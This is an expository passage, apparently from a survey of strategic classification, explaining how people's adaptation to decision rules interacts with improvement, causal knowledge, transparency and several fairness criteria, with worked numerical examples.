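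When costs are linked, a rule can also help one group and harm another. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* proves that some people may become less qualified even under the rule that maximises total improvement across groups. For example, suppose θ = (1, 0) and raising the second feature makes the first easier to raise in one group and harder in the other. If the inverse cost matrices have rows (4, 8), (8, 20) in the first group and (1, −2), (−2, 5) in the second, the best rule for the total is about (0.64, 0.77). It raises qualification by 8.7η in the first group and lowers it by 0.9η in the second. The paper shows that every group improves under moderate conditions, such as when the groups face similar costs.

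### Linear classifiers without negative weights

One way to rule out harmful steps is to allow no negative weights. If every entry of θ and β is zero or more, θ·β cannot be negative. In their 2026 analysis, Shrivastava and colleagues assume that the chance of being qualified is h(x) = g(θ·x), where g never decreases and θ has no negative entries, and they allow only classifiers with non-negative weights. People in their model raise whichever feature gets them to the cutoff with the least effort. Since they never lower a feature, they never become less qualified.

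Qualification is a yes-or-no matter for each person, so the model also has to say who changes. Those who were already qualified stay qualified, and each unqualified person becomes qualified with probability

(h(x′) − h(x)) / (1 − h(x))

For the loan applicant who cuts the debt ratio to 38%, this is 0.06/0.55, or about 11%.

Let b be the score at which people have an even chance of being qualified, and let S be the largest rise in score that anyone would find worthwhile. When all adaptation is gaming, the best cutoff is b + S. Shrivastava and colleagues also prove that this raised cutoff is at least as accurate as the unadjusted cutoff b even when people really do improve.

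- With the cutoff at b, people who start less than S below it move up to it. The lender accepts them all and is wrong about half of them.
- With the cutoff at b + S, the same people cannot profitably reach it and stay where they are. The lender rejects them and is wrong about at most half, since they are no more likely to be qualified than not.
- People who start between b and b + S get accepted either way, but the raised cutoff makes them improve first.

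The result concerns accuracy only. Raising the cutoff also changes who improves, from people just below b to people just above it.

If the decision-maker knows h, the number of examples it needs to learn a good classifier of this kind grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. If it has only an estimate of h, the bound on its error grows with the largest mistake in that estimate at any point people might move to.

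This model does not require separating causal features from non-causal ones, because it assumes that the relation between features and outcomes in the old records still holds after people change their features. This assumption makes the model easy to apply but weakens its guarantee. If having more open credit lines predicts repayment in the records, the model counts opening another one as improvement, even if doing so does not make the person more likely to repay.

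### How an accurate score can do harm

When f and h are curved, a small gradient step changes qualification by about η(∇h(x)·∇f(x)). If the decision-maker uses h itself as the score, this becomes η‖∇h(x)‖², which is never negative. People adapting to an exact score therefore start in a good direction, but they may go too far.

This happens in Xie and Zhang's hiring example from the previous section if the employer's score, h(x) = −4x(x − 1), is also the applicants' true fitness for the job. Applicants with an ability of 0.4 know only the slope of the score and move to 0.8.

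The step, which corresponds to η = 0.5, then lowers their fitness from 0.96 to 0.64, so their effort has made them less suitable for the job. The classifier was exact before and after the move, and the invariance assumption held, so the harm came from the length of the step.

For any η, fitness changes by 0.64η − 2.56η². The change is positive when η is below 0.25 and largest at η = 0.125, when applicants land exactly on the peak. More generally, if the gradient of h changes by at most L per unit of distance, an exact score cannot make anyone less qualified when η is at most 2/L. In this example L is 8, so the limit is again 0.25.

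### Can accuracy, improvement and fair scores go together?

Xie and Zhang consider three goals. The first is accuracy on people's original features. The second is improvement, measured by the average of h(x′) − h(x). The third is to avoid underestimating people, measured by the average of min{f(x) − h(x), 0}, which is zero when nobody's score is below their true chance of being qualified. Giving everyone a score of 1 would meet the third goal, but it would be inaccurate and give nobody a reason to improve.

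Their theorem states that all three goals are guaranteed to reach their maximum together, whatever the population and the costs, if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The decision-maker's set of possible score functions includes h.
2. h is a polynomial of order K or less, where K is people's information level, the number of derivatives of the score that they know.

The first condition lets the decision-maker use the true relation as its score. Xie and Zhang give an example without this condition, in which the employer can use only straight-line scores. Four applicants are below the ideal ability and one is above it. The line that produces the most improvement differs from the line that best predicts suitability, and it encourages all five applicants to raise their ability, which makes the one already above the ideal less suitable.

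The second condition ensures people can work out the whole score from what they know at their own position. For people who know only the slope, h must be linear. If h is logistic, no value of K is high enough. When either condition fails, the goals may still agree in a particular population, but they aren't guaranteed to.

The theorem is too strong in one respect. Its proof assumes that people improve most when they best respond to h itself, but the earlier example with unequal costs contradicts this. In that example, h was linear and people knew the whole score, yet a reweighted rule of the same length produced an improvement of 0.63η, compared with 0.52η for the true weights.

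The two conditions make it possible to guarantee that nobody becomes less qualified. If the decision-maker uses h as the score and people can predict it exactly, they will move from x to x′ only if h(x′) minus the cost of moving is at least h(x), so their qualification cannot fall.

### Why designing for improvement takes causal knowledge

A decision-maker has to know something about θ or h to choose a rule that makes people better qualified. Miller and colleagues prove that choosing such a rule requires learning about causes. They consider a procedure that takes past records and the costs of changing each feature, and either returns a rule that raises average qualification or correctly reports that none exists.

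Suppose we know that open-source contributions and engineering skill are directly linked, but not which causes the other. We treat skill as the qualification and set the costs so that people can change only their contributions. Some rule will then raise skill if contributing builds skill, but no rule will if skill is what leads people to contribute. The procedure must find such a rule if one exists and report failure otherwise, so we can tell from its result which way the causation runs.

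Asking one such question for each link in a causal graph would reveal the direction of every link. Past records alone generally cannot reveal these directions, so no procedure that uses only records and costs can always succeed. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise the average of its effect, which is true in a broad family of models where each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise.

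Miller and colleagues stress that these are not "hardness results per se", because experiments or knowledge of the field can supply the missing information. They also extend the argument to the cost functions in several earlier models, which assume that actions cost more the more they raise qualification. Writing down such a function requires already knowing which features are causal.

Rewarding a causal feature can still make people less qualified, because one action may change several features, including some the decision-maker cannot see. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, give the example of a car insurer that can see whether customers own a car, drive a minivan or hold a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. Only the licence and defensive driving reduce accidents, each by one unit.

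Buying a new car also makes people drive two units more defensively, because they want to protect it. Rewarding car ownership therefore improves safety by 2 for each unit of effort, although owning a car does not itself prevent accidents. Learning to ride a motorcycle makes people two units more reckless, so rewarding a motorcycle licence makes safety worse by 1, although the licence itself helps. Minivan drivers have better safety records because many are cautious parents, but buying a minivan to get a discount does not make anyone safer.

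Causal features have an advantage in prediction. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) studies hidden variables that create misleading correlations. If these variables make outcomes ambiguous only in a limited region of the feature space, and people are willing to move far enough, a classifier based on causal features can reach the lowest possible error because people leave the ambiguous region as they adapt. A classifier that relies on the misleading correlations risks being gamed instead.

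### Learning causes from people's responses

A decision-maker can get causal information by changing its rule and watching what happens. Shavit and colleagues turn this into a procedure for linear rules. If the decision-maker publishes weights β, the average outcome is

average of θ·x + θᵀGβ

where the matrix G converts the weights of a rule into the changes people make. Under the plain gradient response, the second term is the familiar η(θ·β).

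The decision-maker first records the average outcome without publishing a rule. Then, for each visible feature, it publishes a test rule that rewards only that feature and records how much the average outcome rises. These increases give the best direction for β. With d visible features, the procedure takes d + 1 rounds, or one round if the decision-maker tries the rules on separate groups at the same time.

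In the loan example, the rule that rewards paying down debt would raise repayment, but the one that rewards credit lines would not. The car insurer would measure 2 for car ownership, 0 for minivans and −1 for motorcycle licences, without needing to know about defensive driving.

Decisions are less accurate while the tests run, and the decision-maker has to wait for outcomes, which can take years for a long loan. The procedure also assumes that new people arrive in every round.

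*Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021) similarly uses variation in the published rule. Changing the rule changes people's features, and if the change affects outcomes only through those features, the decision-maker can estimate the features' causal effects. It can then calculate, for example, which rule would maximise the grades that admitted students earn at college.

Bechavod and colleagues show that a decision-maker can sometimes learn which features cause an outcome just by refitting its rule. In their example, two features have identical values in the records, so the decision-maker cannot tell which is causal and which is a proxy. Once people start raising only the proxy, the two features differ, and outcomes do not rise with the proxy. Refitting then moves the weight to the causal feature, which encourages people to improve. The more often people change a feature, the more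 accurate its estimate becomes.

A decision-maker learns nothing about a feature that nobody changes. Suppose the true weights are (1, 2), everyone starts at (0, 0), both features are equally hard to change, and the first published rule favours the first feature. Everyone then raises only that feature. Many weights fit the results, and a common convention is to pick the smallest, (1, 0). Under this rule, people again have reason to change only the first feature, so the decision-maker never discovers that the second matters twice as much. Bechavod and colleagues solve this by choosing, among equally good fits, one that puts a large weight on features nobody has changed yet.

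The result applies only when people really change their features. Someone who cheats in an exam raises their mark without learning the material. The mark then looks unrelated to ability, even if learning the material would have raised both.

### Drawing effort into improvement

Even a decision-maker who knows what each kind of effort achieves has to find weights under which people do best by improving. Kleinberg and Raghavan work out when such weights exist, using the example of a teacher who grades students on a test and on homework. Students can study, cheat on the test, or copy their homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework mark.

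The teacher can weight the two marks so that studying is the best choice, even though it is not the fastest way to raise either one. If the marks count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the final grade, and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. If the test counts for 80%, an hour of cheating adds 2.4 points, more than the 2 from studying. When every hour adds the same number of points, as in this example, studying is the best choice as long as neither mark counts for more than two-thirds of the grade.

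Whether a grading scheme can get students to study depends on whether they could earn the same points in less time without studying. To match an hour of studying, they would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, which is 80 minutes in total. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, they would need only 24 minutes of each, or 48 minutes in total, and no sensible grading scheme could get them to spend any time studying.

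Kleinberg and Raghavan prove in general that if some rule in which higher marks never hurt a student can produce a given division of effort, then a weighted sum can too, and an efficient algorithm finds the weights. The weights depend on how much time students have and how quickly returns to effort diminish, but whether suitable weights exist does not.

The teacher has to know how each activity affects each mark, and Miller and colleagues say the need for this kind of causal knowledge is unavoidable. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the problem to features that affect one another through a causal graph and finds that suitable classifiers can be hard to compute even with complete information.

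### Hiding the rule

A decision-maker worried about gaming might keep its rule secret. Shavit and colleagues call this the standard argument against transparency. In the gradient model, people who don't know the slope of the score have no direction to move in, so a perfectly kept secret prevents both gaming and improvement. With θ = (1, 0), hiding the rule (−0.6, 0.8) prevents a loss of 0.6η, but hiding (0.6, 0.8) prevents a gain of the same size.

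Shavit and colleagues give the example of insurers who charge less to drivers who have taken a driving course. The discount can persuade people to take the course only if they know about it. If the course teaches people to drive more safely, new drivers who take it for the discount have fewer accidents, and the insurer pays fewer claims.

People can also usually learn part of a secret rule. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* models people who infer a hidden linear rule from their friends' features and scores. They can learn only about features on which their friends differ. If everyone in a community has the same number of credit lines, people there can't learn from each other's scores how much credit lines count. Suppose the score uses the true weights θ = (0.6, 0.8) and cost is the squared distance. People who know the whole rule improve by η, while people who can learn only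 the first weight improve by 0.36η.

Secrecy makes the most sense for features that people can fake or change without becoming better qualified. But a lender can instead drop such a feature and publish the rest of its rule. If it dropped the number of credit lines, for example, its score would be less accurate for people who have not adapted, but applicants would still know that paying down debt helps.

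## Theory of how adaptation affects fairness between groups

Whether adaptation widens or narrows the gap between two groups can depend entirely on how people respond. In an invented example, a single feature x is 0 for everyone in group A and −2 for everyone in group B, so the gap is 2. The score is logistic, f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The table shows where the groups end up under four models of response.

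| How people respond | Group A ends at | Group B ends at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient response, η = 4 | 1.00 | −1.58 | 2.58 |
| Everyone takes a step of 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Best response to a cutoff at x = 1, with ample budgets | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The same cutoff, but nobody can move more than 1.5 | 1 | −2 | 3 |

The gradient response widens the gap because low scorers take shorter steps under a logistic score. With a cutoff, people in B either move three times as far as people in A or don't move at all. Each group starts in the same place in every row, so the differences in the results come only from the response model.

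Whether adaptation widens the gap between groups also depends on how the gap is measured. When everyone takes the same step, the gap in features stays at 2, but the gap in scores grows from 0.38 to 0.46. Most theorems in this area assume that people best respond to a cutoff and that all adaptation is gaming, so their conclusions may not hold for other kinds of response.

### Unequal costs

Changing a feature often costs one group more than another. Costs include more than money, and the same fee can be a greater sacrifice for a poor family than for a rich one. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves that this difference in costs is enough to make a decision-maker's mistakes favour the group with lower costs. In the paper's model, the decision-maker knows both groups' costs and wants to accept exactly those who were qualified before they adapted,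 but has to apply the same rule to both groups, as anti-discrimination law often requires.

Suppose that without coaching, exam marks in both groups would be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and people who would get at least 50 are qualified. Coaching raises marks without making anyone better qualified. Acceptance adds 1 to a person's utility, and every ten marks gained through coaching subtract 0.25 in group A and 0.5 in group B. People in A will therefore add up to 40 marks to get in, and people in B up to 20. A cutoff of 90 would accept exactly the qualified people in A, because only those who started at 50 or above would reach it. The equivalent cutoff for B would be 70.

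| Cutoff | Unqualified people who get in | Qualified people who don't | Average cost of reaching the cutoff for qualified people in A | The same in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | A, from 30 to 50 | None | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 80 | A, from 40 to 50 | B, from 50 to 60 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 90 | None | B, from 50 to 70 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

A cutoff below 70 or above 90 would only add mistakes. Within that range, the decision-maker can accept unqualified people from A, refuse qualified people from B, or do both, but never refuses qualified people from A or accepts unqualified people from B. Hu and colleagues prove this for any distribution of marks and any penalties for the two kinds of mistake. They extend it to several features when the true rule is linear and the total cost of changing the features is the sum of the costs of changing each one.

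If the groups are the same size, all three cutoffs in the table make the same number of mistakes, so we can't choose between them on accuracy. This is a special case. If each extra mark is harder to gain than the last, as seems likely near the top of an exam, the most accurate cutoff is the one that is perfect for A, and its only mistakes are rejections of qualified people in B. If each extra mark is easier to gain than the last, the most accurate cutoff is the one that is perfect for B.

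### The burden on qualified people

Error counts leave out what people spend to get the right decision. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this with the social burden, the average over qualified people of the least each would have to spend to be accepted:

social burden = E[ min c(x, x′) over all accepted x′ | y = 1 ]

The last two columns of the table give this figure for each group. It includes qualified people who would give up because acceptance would take too much effort, so it doesn't depend on how people actually respond.

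Milli and colleagues prove that any cutoff more accurate than the unadjusted one also imposes a higher social burden. They assume that features associated with a higher chance of being qualified take more effort to reach, and that moving to features associated with a lower chance takes none. Under these assumptions, only raising the cutoff reduces successful gaming, and qualified people below the new cutoff must spend effort to reach it. In the exam example, a cutoff of 50 requires no effort from qualified people but lets in unqualified people with marks as low as 10 in A and 30 in B.

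The difference between the two groups' burdens is the social gap. If qualified people in both groups have the same features, but changing them costs κ times as much in B, then

social gap = (κ − 1) × (social burden of A)

In the exam example κ is 2, so the gap equals A's burden. The gap rises from 0.10 at a cutoff of 70 to 0.40 at a cutoff of 90, although both cutoffs produce the same number of mistakes.

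A social gap can also arise when costs are equal, if qualified people in one group tend to have lower scores. For example, if an employer treats grammatical errors in an application as a sign of carelessness, careful applicants who are not native speakers will score lower. Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of costs, this gap also grows as the cutoff rises.

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in 301,536 US credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. When they assumed that each extra point costs everyone the same amount, raising the cutoff widened the social gap at every cost they tried. The difference in scores comes from the data, but they chose the costs, so the size of the social gap is only illustrative.

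Whether the gap grows with the cutoff depends partly on how one measures it. If one counts what people gain from the decision minus what they spend, B still does no better than A, but the gap need not grow, because once the cutoff is so high that people in both groups give up, they all end up with nothing.

Milli and colleagues conclude that a decision-maker should often choose a cutoff between the unadjusted one and the most accurate one. In their example, an aid organisation responding to a disaster has reason to avoid a strict rule, because people in real need may find it very hard to change their features. But it also has reason not to ignore gaming, which diverts scarce aid.

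### Subsidies

Hu and colleagues show that paying part of the disadvantaged group's costs can leave both groups worse off, because the decision-maker who pays the subsidy may also raise the cutoff.

In the example, the single feature runs from 0 to 1, and people are qualified from 0.4 upwards in A and from 0.3 upwards in B. Without a subsidy, the decision-maker does best with a cutoff of 0.398. This classifies everyone in B correctly but accepts unqualified people in A who start between 0.272 and 0.4. If the decision-maker can offer a subsidy, it does best to pay 44% of B's costs and raise the cutoff to 0.546. This classifies everyone in A correctly but rejects qualified people in B who start between 0.3 and 0.348.

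Those in B who still get in are also worse off. Someone who starts at 0.35 used to pay 0.47 and now pays 0.99, even after the subsidy. Someone at 0.45 used to get in without changing anything and now pays 0.46. People in A face the higher cutoff without a subsidy, so only the decision-maker gains.

The theorem proves that this can happen but doesn't show that it usually does. Hu and colleagues give further examples, including one where the decision-maker considers refusing a qualified person twice as bad as accepting an unqualified one. The harm comes from the higher cutoff, so they suggest that a decision-maker who wants to help should keep the rule unchanged when introducing the subsidy.

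Subsidies may work better when they pay only for improvement. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) analyses a subsidy that lowers the cost of genuine improvement but not the cost of gaming. As the subsidy approaches the full cost, the difference between the groups' costs falls to zero, which is almost automatic because a full subsidy makes improvement free for everyone. The paper also proves that once the subsidy is large enough, increasing it further reduces the difference in how many people from each group choose genuine improvement.

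Unequal costs of adapting remain a problem even when adaptation brings real improvement. Hu and colleagues suggest that the problem may then be worse, because the group with lower costs actually becomes better qualified, so the resulting inequality looks justified.

### When a fair classifier becomes less fair

A decision-maker can train a classifier to satisfy a fairness measure such as demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates across groups. Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021) show in *Unfairness Despite Awareness* that once people adapt, such a classifier can be less fair by that measure than one trained without a fairness requirement. They call this a fairness reversal, and it can occur even when adapting is equally difficult for every group.

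Suppose marks are spread evenly from 40 to 100 in group A and from 0 to 60 in group B. An ordinary classifier has a cutoff of 70, which accepts 50% of A and nobody from B. A decision-maker who wants to narrow this gap raises the cutoff to 85, which accepts 25% of A and still nobody from B. If everyone can then add up to 40 marks, the two cutoffs in effect fall to 30 and 45:

| Cutoff | Gap before adaptation | A accepted after adaptation | B accepted after adaptation | Gap after adaptation |
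|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (ordinary) | 50 points | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| 85 ("fair") | 25 points | 92% | 25% | 67 points |

The gap between the groups is small when a cutoff accepts almost nobody or almost everybody, and largest in between. The higher cutoff looked fair because it accepted so few people. Adaptation widens the gap because people from A whom the higher cutoff had excluded can now meet it, while most people in B still can't.

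For classifiers that use a single feature, Estornell and colleagues prove that a reversal occurs for some range of budgets if and only if the fair cutoff is higher than the ordinary one. In the example, the range is from just over 30 marks to just under 85, so with a budget of 10 marks the fair cutoff is still fairer. The theorem also holds for equal opportunity, under extra assumptions about how group membership and qualification vary with the feature.

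A decision-maker will tend to raise the cutoff when the advantaged group is over-represented just above the ordinary cutoff, because the people this excludes are mostly from that group. The stricter classifier can also become more accurate than the ordinary one after people adapt, because it is harder to game.

Estornell and colleagues looked for reversals in data on reoffending, law students' bar exam results and crime in US communities. In all but one of the single-feature examples they plot from the first two datasets, the fair cutoff was higher than the ordinary one. When classifiers used many features, simulated gaming often produced reversals in the law school and community crime data, but rarely in the reoffending data.

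*Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) finds that hiding a fairness constraint, which a decision-maker might do to prevent this problem, leads to the rejection of qualified people. Judging from Estornell and colleagues' theorem, it is safer to narrow the gap by accepting more people from the disadvantaged group than by accepting fewer from the advantaged one.

### Fairness rules and the reasons to adapt

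A fairness rule also changes who has a reason to adapt. Zhang, Khalili and colleagues, in *Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation* (2022), model people who know whether they are qualified but can't be sure what features they will end up with. Gaming improves their likely features, and they game if

P(accepted if they game) − P(accepted if they don't) ≥ cost

where the cost varies from person to person.

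Suppose the unqualified people in a group are equally likely to get any mark from 0 to 60, and gaming adds 10 marks. With a cutoff of 70, gaming gives them practically no chance of acceptance, so nobody games. If the decision-maker lowers the group's cutoff to 50 for fairness, gaming raises their chance from 1/6 to 1/3. If the costs of gaming are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, a third of them have a cost below this 1/6 gain and now game. A fairness rule that moved the cutoff out of reach would reduce gaming. Zhang and colleagues derive conditions for both outcomes.

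*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) studies people who can choose between gaming and improving. It considers a fairness constraint that raises the cutoff for the advantaged group and lowers it for the disadvantaged one. For some positions of the cutoffs, this gives the advantaged group more reason to improve and the disadvantaged group less. In the paper's numerical experiments, this side effect was worse when the decision-maker did not anticipate adaptation. Although lowering a group's cutoff avoids the fairness reversal, it may slow the group's improvement.

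### Fairness measured by effort

Demographic parity and equal opportunity ignore how hard it is for people to change a decision about them. *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies* (Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi, 2019) proposes measures that account for this effort. One, bounded-effort fairness, requires that with at most δ units of effort, members of each group can gain the same average reward, such as a rise in their predicted grade.

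They measure effort by a person's rank within their own group. For a feature where higher values are better, the effort of moving from x to x′ is

max{0, Q(x′) − Q(x)}

where Q(x) is the share of the person's group at or below x. Suppose a student wants to go from five hours of study a week to ten. If 30% of the student's group study for five hours or less and 50% for ten or less, the effort is 0.20. If the figures are 60% and 95%, it is 0.35. The idea is that if few people in a group have reached a certain level, circumstances probably make it hard to reach.

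Rank measures effort poorly at the top of a group. Someone with the highest value in their group already has Q(x) = 1, so moving to a much higher value counts as no effort, apart from any fixed amount added for making a change.

Heidari and colleagues applied the measure to three models that predict students' grades. Which groups were disadvantaged depended on the model, and the ranking of the models could change with the effort level δ. Any claim of bounded-effort unfairness therefore needs to specify δ.

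Guldogan, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Equal Improvability*, look only at people whom the classifier refuses. Their standard requires that the same share of refused people in each group could get in with effort of at most δ:

P(accepted after best effort | refused at first, group) is the same for every group

Only changes to causal features count as effort. The comparison with bounded effort uses a yes-or-no version of that older measure, which is the share of the whole group that is both refused at first and able to be accepted with effort δ.

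Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people, and the classifier refuses 20 in A and 80 in B. If 10 of the refused people in each group could get in with effort δ, the classifier is fair under bounded effort, because they make up 10% of each group. It is unfair under equal improvability, because they make up 50% of the refused people in A but only 12.5% of those in B. If 40 of the refused people in B could get in, the classifier would instead be fair under equal improvability (50% of the refused people in each group) and unfair under bounded effort (10% of A and 40% of B).

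The bounded-effort share is the equal-improvability share multiplied by the share of the group that the classifier refuses. A classifier that meets any two of bounded effort, equal improvability and demographic parity therefore also meets the third.

Equal improvability ignores the share of each group that the classifier rejects, so a classifier that rejects 20% of one group and 80% of another can fully satisfy it. It also allows everyone the same amount of effort, measured in the same units, so it misses differences in how hard it is for each group to change its features, which Hu and colleagues study and Heidari and colleagues try to capture with ranks.

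A classifier can be trained for equal improvability without losing much accuracy. On income records from California, where education was the only feature people could improve, one of Guldogan and colleagues' methods cut the disparity from 3.1 to 0.6 percentage points, while the error rate rose from 18.4% to 19.3%.

### Equal improvability over several rounds

Guldogan and colleagues also simulated what happens when people and the classifier keep changing. Each of two groups has one normally distributed feature, and the top 20% of the whole population count as qualified. In each round, the decision-maker sets a separate cutoff for each group under some fairness rule, with an error rate of at most 10%. Refused people then raise their feature by

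1/(g + 0.25)²

where g is their distance from the cutoff. The simulation calculates each group's new mean and standard deviation and starts the next round with normal distributions that have those values.

The experiment used four pairs of starting distributions and measured how much the two groups' distributions differed after each round. In three of the four cases, the groups ended up more alike under equal improvability, bounded effort, demographic parity or a rule that equalises average effort than under a classifier with no fairness rule. Equal improvability reduced the difference fastest, and its lead was visible after three rounds.

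The response formula probably helps equal improvability perform best. Under this formula, someone 2 units below the cutoff moves up by 0.2, and someone 1 unit below moves up by 0.64. Someone just below the cutoff moves up by 16, which is at least eight times any group's initial standard deviation. People close to the cutoff therefore account for much of a group's progress, and equal improvability equalises the share of refused people who are close. Guldogan and colleagues report that it also did well under another response model, where most of the other rules made the groups less alike. That is better evidence, but neither model is based on observed behaviour.

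Equal improvability sometimes agrees with an older standard, demographic parity. Guldogan and colleagues prove that if both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, equal improvability puts each group's cutoff the same distance from its mean. The groups then have equal acceptance rates, as demographic parity requires.

### Similar people, different treatment

A rule can treat two groups equally on average and still treat two very similar people differently. Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar treatment, so it compares two real people rather than one person with a counterfactual version of that person. Formally, the difference in treatment between people with features x₁ and x₂ can be at most M‖x₁ − x₂‖ for some constant M.

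Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that a fixed cutoff violates this standard once people adapt, whether treatment means the decision or the cost of adapting. In the exam example with a cutoff of 80, someone in group B who starts at 61 adapts at a cost of 0.95 and is accepted. Someone who starts at 59 doesn't adapt, because the cost would exceed the value of acceptance, and is rejected. However large M is, two people on opposite sides of 60 can be close enough to break the limit.

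Even without adaptation, a fixed cutoff treats people just above and just below it differently. Adaptation moves this jump in treatment from 80 to 60 and adds a jump in cost.

Zuo and Khalili solve this by drawing the cutoff at random. If it is equally likely to be anywhere from 70 to 90, the person at 61 gets in 55% of the time and the person at 59 gets in 45%. Their average costs are 0.40 and 0.35. The theorem limits how likely the cutoff is to fall in any narrow range, and a linear program (a standard kind of optimisation problem) finds approximately the most accurate distribution within that limit. An extra constraint can equalise acceptance rates between groups.

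The solution equalises people's chances but not their results, so two nearly identical people can still draw different cutoffs, and the one with the higher cutoff may reasonably feel unfairly treated. The calculation also depends on people knowing their cutoff before they decide how much to change, so the decision-maker has to hold the lottery and announce the result first.

Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Independent Manipulation* that individual fairness changes how people adapt. If similar people must receive the same decision, an applicant can be accepted by becoming similar to someone who has already been accepted. For instance, a job candidate might rewrite their CV to resemble a recent hire's. The best response then depends on the features of the people already accepted, as well as on the applicant's own features and the classifier.

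Their training method simulates people changing to become more like the accepted peers they can see, randomly varies which peers are visible, and fits the classifier to the result. In their experiments, this made decisions about similar people more consistent.

Imitation is most plausible when people don't know the rule. Someone who knew the whole classifier could work out the easiest way to be accepted without copying anyone. If people mostly see accepted applicants from their own group, a group with few accepted applicants will have fewer examples to copy. Imitation could then preserve an existing gap even when adapting is equally difficult for both groups.

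## Counterfactual fairness of outcomes after people adapt

Individual fairness compares people with similar features, but group membership may already have shaped those features. If girls face obstacles at school that lower their exam marks, a woman probably knows more than a man with the same mark. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) therefore compares each person with the person they would have been in another group.

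### Structural causal models

Working out what someone's marks would have been requires a structural causal model. The model consists of observable variables such as sex and exam marks, unobserved background variables U, and an equation for each observable variable that gives its value from its causes.

Kusner and colleagues build one for US law students. In their model, race, sex and an unobserved variable, the student's knowledge K, all affect three marks: the undergraduate average, the score on the law school entrance exam and the average grade in the first year. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers, where A is 1 for women and 0 for men:

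undergraduate average = 3.0 + K − 0.4A

first-year grade = K − 0.3A

Suppose a woman has an undergraduate average of 3.1. Her marks as a man follow in three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the background variables from the record. Here K = 3.1 − 3.0 + 0.4 = 0.5.
2. Action: change A from 1 to 0 and leave K alone.
3. Prediction: recalculate everything else. Her undergraduate average becomes 3.5, and her first-year grade becomes 0.5 instead of 0.2.

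The real equations also contain random noise, so abduction gives a range of likely values for K and the last step gives a range of likely grades.

### Counterfactual fairness

A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x in group a, and every other group a′,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides describe the same person. The subscript A←a′ means that the model recalculates the prediction with the person's group changed to a′ and their background variables unchanged.

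A prediction meets this standard if it uses only variables that group membership does not affect. In the law school model, it can use K but none of the three marks. Leaving out race and sex is not enough. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, a car insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. If people of one race also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, the insurer overcharges them without using race.

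Using records of 21,790 students, Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year grades with a typical error of 0.873 from all the features and 0.894 without race and sex. Their two counterfactually fair predictions were slightly less accurate. One used an estimate of each student's knowledge and had an error of 0.929. The other used only the parts of the undergraduate average and entrance score that race and sex do not predict, and had an error of 0.918.

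Counterfactual fairness differs from demographic parity. A school could meet demographic parity by admitting the best men and choosing the same share of women by lottery, but this would not be counterfactually fair, because a woman with excellent marks would have had a far better chance of admission as a man. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, rejects a published claim that the two standards are equivalent.

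### Looking ahead to the outcome

Equal predictions can lead to unequal outcomes. *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness* (Zuo, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a loan applicant who can repay but could not if they belonged to another group. A counterfactually fair lender offers both versions of this person the loan with the same probability. If both get it, the one who cannot repay defaults and ends up with a worse credit score.

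Zuo and colleagues therefore apply the counterfactual test to the person's qualification after they have adapted. The qualification is a number here, such as a grade, and they treat it as the outcome. If Y is the outcome before adaptation and Y′ the outcome afterwards, lookahead counterfactual fairness (LCF) requires that

P(Y′_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Y′_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Relaxed LCF asks only that adaptation narrow the gap between the two worlds:

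|Y′_{A←a}(U) − Y′_{A←a′}(U)| < |Y_{A←a}(U) − Y_{A←a′}(U)| with probability 1

People in this model respond to the score f by changing their background variables, instead of moving their features directly:

U′ = U + η∇_U f

The invariance assumption here is that people's features and outcome follow from the same structural equations after they adapt as before. For example, a law student who wants a better score learns more, and the extra knowledge raises all of her marks.

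### Why a counterfactually fair predictor can leave the gap

Zuo and colleagues give an example with one feature, x = u₁, and an outcome y = u₂ + x + A, where A is −1 or 1. Everyone's outcome therefore differs by 2 between the two worlds. The most accurate counterfactually fair prediction is u₁ + u₂. Its slope is 1 in both background variables, so with η = 1 each person raises both by 1. This raises their outcome by 2 whichever group they belong to, so the gap between the two worlds is still 2.

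The theorem generalises this example. If a person's present outcome differs between the two worlds, every counterfactually fair predictor violates LCF, because it gives both versions of the person the same incentive. They then change their background variables in the same way, and group membership affects the outcome as before.

This argument works when group membership adds a fixed amount to the outcome, but the theorem is too broad because it covers any causal model. Suppose a grade is u + 0.2A, capped at 1, where u is between 0 and 0.7 and A is 0 or 1. The score f = u is counterfactually fair. With η = 1, everyone raises u by 1 and gets a grade of 1 whether A is 0 or 1, so LCF holds, contrary to the theorem. The proof assumes outcomes that differ before people respond will still differ afterwards.

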